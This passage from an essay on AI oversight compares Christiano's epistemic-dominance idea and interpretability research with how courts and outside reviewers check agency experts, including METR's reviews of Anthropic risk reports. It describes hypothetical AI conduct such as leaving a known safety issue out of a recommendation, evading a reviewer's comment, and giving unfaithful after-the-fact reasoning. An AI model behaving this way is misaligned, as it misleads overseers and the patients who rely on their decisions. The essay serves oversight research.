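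The definition has to specify what it means for a program to know something. Christiano treats the overseer's answers to questions as its beliefs. The AI may not answer honestly, so the definition allows any reasonable way of inferring its beliefs from its behaviour. For example, an observer can assume that a chess program is trying to win and work out from its moves what it must believe about the position. If a program outputs 1 for a certain number, and would have output 0 had the number not been prime, then it knows that the number is prime. By the same reasoning, an AI that advises waiting, but would have advised switching had the blood test been reassuring, knows about the test regardless of what it writes.

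The overseer's beliefs must "epistemically dominate" any beliefs that an observer could ascribe to the AI in these ways. Christiano doesn't require the overseer to be more accurate on every question, which is impossible, since even learning a true fact moves some estimates in the wrong direction. The test is whose estimate a third party would trust after hearing about both:

𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

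Here 𝔼 is the third party's expectation, 𝔼¹ the overseer's and 𝔼² the AI's. X is any quantity with a limited range, and Φ is any suitably simple information about what the overseer and the AI believe. The equation requires the third party to keep relying on the overseer's estimate of X, even after learning what the AI believes.

Suppose the overseer puts the chance that the switch will harm patients at 5%, while the AI's behaviour implies 30%. If the third party would settle on 25% after hearing both figures, the AI has information that the overseer lacks. But if the overseer has read the laboratory report and knows that the laboratory has already replaced the test, the third party might keep the overseer's 5%. Dominance requires that the third party keep the overseer's estimate of every such quantity. No single overseer could dominate every possible AI, so Christiano lets the overseer's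 resources grow with the AI's and hopes that the overseer would need only slightly more than the AI has.

The standard depends on who the third party is. A purchasing manager might trust the overseer completely when a laboratory technician would not, and Christiano considers this a flaw in the definition. The standard also covers only what the AI knows. If neither the AI nor anyone else has opened the report, an overseer could fully meet the standard and still approve a harmful switch.

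### Reasoning that nobody can follow

Unmentioned influences are hardest to find when the AI thinks in a way that people don't. Suppose developers try many programs, keep one that has predicted well and use it for new questions. If the program reasons from readable premises, the overseer can check those premises against past results and follow the steps. But if it simulates every atom in a room containing Alice and Bob, the overseer has to work out which atoms make up Alice before learning anything about her from the simulation.

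Christiano's example of alien reasoning is a program that fills in a large table of numbers, subject to certain mathematical constraints, and reads its forecast from one cell. Each row and column stands for some fact about the world, but nothing in the program identifies which one. The forecasts are usually right, so the other cells probably contain accurate information too. The overseer can easily check that the program predicts well, but can't interpret the other cells without discovering what the rows and columns mean. An understandable argument for why the method works might be far longer than the program, or might not exist.

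A program like this might forecast more treatment errors after the switch because one of its rows tracks unreliable blood tests. The warning would be useful, but the hospital wouldn't know what to fix. Christiano hoped that a careful reasoner could find the right labels by looking for the simplest ones that explain both the constraints and the program's success, but he called this discussion speculative. He also thought that none of the practical schemes he listed, including debate, was likely to be universal without more mechanisms.

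Interpretability is one possible method, and researchers can already use it to answer some narrow questions. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites researchers who read models' internal activity and found that some had settled on an answer early and then kept writing reasoning. An overseer who knew this would trust the later reasoning less as an account of how the model decided. Arcuschin and colleagues cite Karvonen and Marks, who found that a model's internal representations of demographic traits cause biases like the ones in the hiring experiment. Changing a representation inside the model is another version of the basic test, and it could work even when the AI is relying on a remembered fact and there is no document to edit.

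*Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, examines how AI systems may become harder to oversee, and counts a model's internal activity among five sources of evidence for overseers, alongside its behaviour and its chain of thought. Karvonen and Marks also had the advantage of knowing that they were looking for race and gender. The hospital could check whether its AI was representing a problem with laboratory tests when it wrote its recommendation, but only after somebody had suggested laboratory tests. A tool that listed every concept active in the model while it read about the two drugs would not need the suggestion, but the overseer would have to recognise the blood test among hundreds of concepts that had no effect on the answer.

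## How courts and outside reviewers check an expert's coverage

American judges regularly check the reasoning of experts who know more than they do. Federal agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) employ chemists, engineers and economists, but the judges who review their rules are lawyers. These judges have no full list of what an agency should have considered, so they leave most of the search for omissions to other people.

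### Comment, answer and review

Most federal rules go through a procedure called notice and comment:

1. The agency publishes a proposed rule with its reasons.
2. Anyone may send in comments, including companies, state governments and private citizens.
3. The agency publishes the final rule with an explanation that answers the significant comments. Roughly speaking, a comment is significant if it would call for a change in the rule, supposing it were right.
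4. People whom the rule harms may sue. The court then asks whether the rule is "arbitrary and capricious", and a rule can fail this test because the agency ignored an important aspect of the problem.

The court may not replace the agency's judgement with its own. It only has to decide whether the agency dealt with a point, not how much the point matters, which would be far harder for someone who knows less. If the agency loses, the court usually sends the rule back, and the agency may reach the same decision again with better reasons.

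The hospital could copy this by circulating the AI's draft recommendation to its departments and suppliers. Suppose a laboratory technician replies that the cheaper drug distorts a blood test. The overseer may never have thought about blood tests, but can now check whether the AI's final recommendation deals with the technician's point.

### The missing airbags

In 1977 the US Department of Transportation ordered carmakers to fit new cars with either airbags or automatic seatbelts, which work without the occupant doing anything. It expected about 60% of cars to have airbags. By 1981 carmakers were planning to put automatic belts in about 99% of cars. Owners could detach most of these belts once and leave them detached. The department's safety agency doubted that the detachable belts would do much good, and cancelled the whole requirement.

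The U.S. Supreme Court's ruling on that decision, *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983), is still the leading case on ignored considerations. If the belts were the problem, the agency could have required airbags, but its explanation never discussed this option. The Court told the agency to consider the matter further, keep the standard, or amend it in a way that its analysis supported.

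The judges did not need engineering knowledge to notice the gap, because airbags were in the standard the agency was cancelling. They added that an agency need not consider "every alternative device and thought conceivable by the mind of man".

All nine U.S. Supreme Court justices agreed that the agency had failed to consider requiring airbags, but they split over the belts. Five thought the agency had overlooked passengers' inertia. An ordinary belt protects only people who fasten it on every trip, while a detachable automatic belt works until someone detaches it, so more people might end up wearing one. The other four, in a partial dissent by William Rehnquist, found the agency's view of the belts reasonable enough. The split suggests that judges find it easier to agree that an expert has missed an option altogether than that an expert has given one too little thought.

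Having to reconsider seems to have changed the department's decision. It later required automatic protection in all new cars, phased in over four years from September 1986, according to a Justice Department brief. The same president was in office for both the cancellation and the new rule.

### An answer that avoids the question

*Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), a U.S. Supreme Court case, concerned a comment that the EPA had noticed but not answered. The EPA wanted 23 states to cut ozone-forming pollution that drifts across their borders. To choose the control measures, it looked for the point at which further spending would improve the air very little. Commenters warned that some states might drop out of the plan, and that the EPA would then have to redo its assessment because the remaining states would have a different mix of industries.

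The EPA responded by adding a clause keeping the plan in force for whichever states remained. Courts then blocked its action against 12 of the 23 states, which accounted for over 70% of the emissions the EPA had meant to address. The Supreme Court paused the plan by five votes to four. The majority wrote that "awareness is not itself an explanation" and found that the EPA hadn't explained why the number of states didn't affect its calculation. It did not find that the number did affect it.

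The hospital's AI could avoid answering the technician's comment in the same way, by replying that every other department will switch whatever the laboratory decides. An overseer who knows no pharmacology can see that this reply doesn't address misread blood tests.

The opinion shows how little a judge may know about the subject of a case. As first issued, it made the embarrassing error of calling the pollutant nitrous oxide, which is laughing gas, when the EPA's plan was about nitrogen oxides. The majority could still tell that a comment had gone unanswered, but it is less clear that they could tell whether it deserved an answer. Justice Amy Coney Barrett argued in dissent that the EPA's method appeared not to depend on the number of states. The majority declined to consider this, mainly because the government had not argued it. *The Supreme Court Pauses the Good Neighbor Plan*, from the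 Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, criticizes the Court's haste in ruling on an important public health measure without full briefing.

The EPA published a fuller explanation after the Court had heard the case, but the Court couldn't consider it because the Clean Air Act limits judges to the reasons an agency gave when it issued the rule. This stops an agency from deciding first and finding its reasons after someone sues. An overseer has a similar reason to discount what an AI says about the blood test after a challenge, since the later explanation may have played no part in the recommendation. But the hospital, unlike the Court, should still read the explanation, because it might be right.

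### Points that nobody raises

People who challenge a rule in court must normally have raised their objection with the agency first. The Clean Air Act requires them to raise it "with reasonable specificity" during the comment period. This lets the agency respond while it can still change the rule, and it prevents objectors from saving their best argument for court.

Judges disagree about how specific a comment has to be. The majority in the *Ohio* case asked only whether the EPA had notice of the objection in substance. Barrett thought the commenters had merely criticised the EPA for proposing its plan before it had finished rejecting the states' own plans, according to the law firm Cooley (2024). Some specificity is necessary, because otherwise an objector could write "please consider all the risks" and later claim to have raised any problem that came to light.

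Courts usually won't consider a point that nobody raised with the agency. They make exceptions for flaws so obvious that the agency should have seen them unprompted, and the missing airbags would probably qualify. Under the Clean Air Act, someone whose grounds for objecting arose after the comment period can ask the agency to reconsider. Neither exception helps much with a consideration that nobody has thought of. When a rule survives review, we learn that the agency gave reasonable answers to the points people raised, but not whether it considered everything relevant.

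So if the technician is on leave when the hospital circulates its draft, the AI's answer could pass even though it omits the blood test. The hospital has less reason than a court to be strict about deadlines. Courts want disputes to end so that people can rely on the rules, but a hospital that hears about the blood test a month late should reopen the decision.

### The price of wider coverage

When experts must consider more, their reviews take longer and a project's opponents have more grounds to sue. The Supreme Court limited what environmental reviews must cover in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry oil out of a remote part of Utah, after an environmental review of more than 3,600 pages. A lower court found the review inadequate because it hadn't fully analysed the extra drilling the railway would encourage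 or the oil refining hundreds of miles away.

All eight justices who took part sided with the board. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for five of them, gave several reasons. Agencies are better placed than courts to make the technical and practical judgements that determine how far a review should reach and how detailed it should be, so courts should accept any choice within a broad range of reasonable ones. The law requires agencies to study environmental effects but doesn't require any particular decision. The drilling and refining would be separate projects, over which the board had no authority. And strict courts had led nervous agencies to write ever longer reviews, at great cost to the people waiting to build.

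Kavanaugh added that a flawed review need not undo an approval unless there is reason to think the agency might have decided differently with a better review. This resembles the test for completeness, but a court often can't tell what an agency would have decided after an analysis it never carried out.

The other three justices, led by Sonia Sotomayor, reached the same result on narrower grounds. They reasoned that the law did not allow the board to reject the railway over what other companies would do with the oil, so studying those effects would have served no purpose. They thought the majority's broader remarks on policy were unnecessary. Environmental groups objected that agencies could now ignore harms that everyone can foresee.

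I find the narrower reasoning safer for AI oversight. It excludes a consideration because that consideration could not affect the decision, and an overseer can check this. Broad deference lets experts decide what their own answers have to cover. An AI with the same freedom could rule that laboratory tests are outside the scope of a purchasing question, and its overseer would have to accept this if it sounded reasonable. But an overseer who demands an analysis of everything could get 3,600 pages and miss the blood test among them.

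The decision concerned environmental reviews, so the duty to answer significant comments on a proposed rule still stands.

### An outside review of an AI company

AI companies have begun to publish documents that resemble an agency's explanation of a rule. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) presents its case on misalignment (the danger that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend) as a series of numbered claims. One is "Threat modeling is sufficient", which means roughly that the company has not overlooked an important way its models could cause a catastrophe. This is a claim of completeness, so an outsider can't confirm it by reading the report.

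Three researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it but did neither, and its feedback led only to minor changes.

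The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026. But they believed this mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. The disagreement about reasons matters because limited abilities stop being a reason for confidence as models improve.

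The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public version might not have learned this. Giving a reviewer access to more material may therefore help an overseer more than finding a cleverer reviewer.

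Even so, the three saw only what Anthropic's staff had chosen to write down. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Mowshowitz reads the August report fairly positively, but assumes that the company has not silently left out the worst. To test such an assumption, reviewers need the underlying records as well as a longer summary. At the hospital, those records would be the AI's search log and the documents it opened.

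METR had more evidence when it reviewed another part of the same report, on the risks of using AI to automate AI research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on the private version of the report and a large amount of other unpublished data. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

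*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what a reader of the public version would have missed. The public report said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public sentence may well have been true, like everything in the hospital AI's silent answer.

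The public still can't check most of this. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still disclose that there were redactions and describe in general terms what it couldn't discuss. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra argues that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on judgements whose basis they can't see. The Clean Air Act is stricter with the EPA, which may not base a rule on data it has left out of the public record.

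### Where the comparison breaks down

The commenters on the EPA's plan included state environmental departments, power companies and a cement association. Most of them knew their own plants in detail and stood to lose money if the EPA got something wrong. The Wisconsin Paper Council, for instance, pointed out that controls on pulp and paper mills would lower ozone in downwind states by at most 0.0117 parts per billion. A judge, or anyone else outside the industry, probably wouldn't have thought to ask about that. Like debate, this system relies heavily on competition between interested parties to bring up such considerations.

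Anthropic's misalignment claims had three reviewers, all from METR. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that METR has too few people for the job and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. The October review, published a month later, shows that METR will criticise the company in public, but not whether its staff share the company's blind spots.

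METR also cannot make Anthropic respond to its reviews. A court can block a rule until the agency addresses a comment, but AI companies choose whether to respond to their reviewers, and sometimes they do. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR then issued an updated review, expecting the company to revise the public text.

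Relying on self-interest to find omissions also leaves gaps. The company that makes the hospital's current drug would have a strong incentive to find out that the cheaper rival drug distorts a blood test, and to tell the hospital. Patients have more at stake, but few would read a purchasing proposal, so the hospital would have to ask someone to read it for them.

Copies of an AI model could comment on every draft at almost no cost. But a thousand copies would know much the same things, and none would have a business at stake, as a paper mill does, so a trainer would have to motivate them with rewards, as debate does. People can't comment on every answer in training, so an overseer could reserve the full procedure for large decisions, such as the drug purchase, and a random sample of the rest. Any point the commenters raised that the AI had left out could then become a new criterion for grading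 its other answers.
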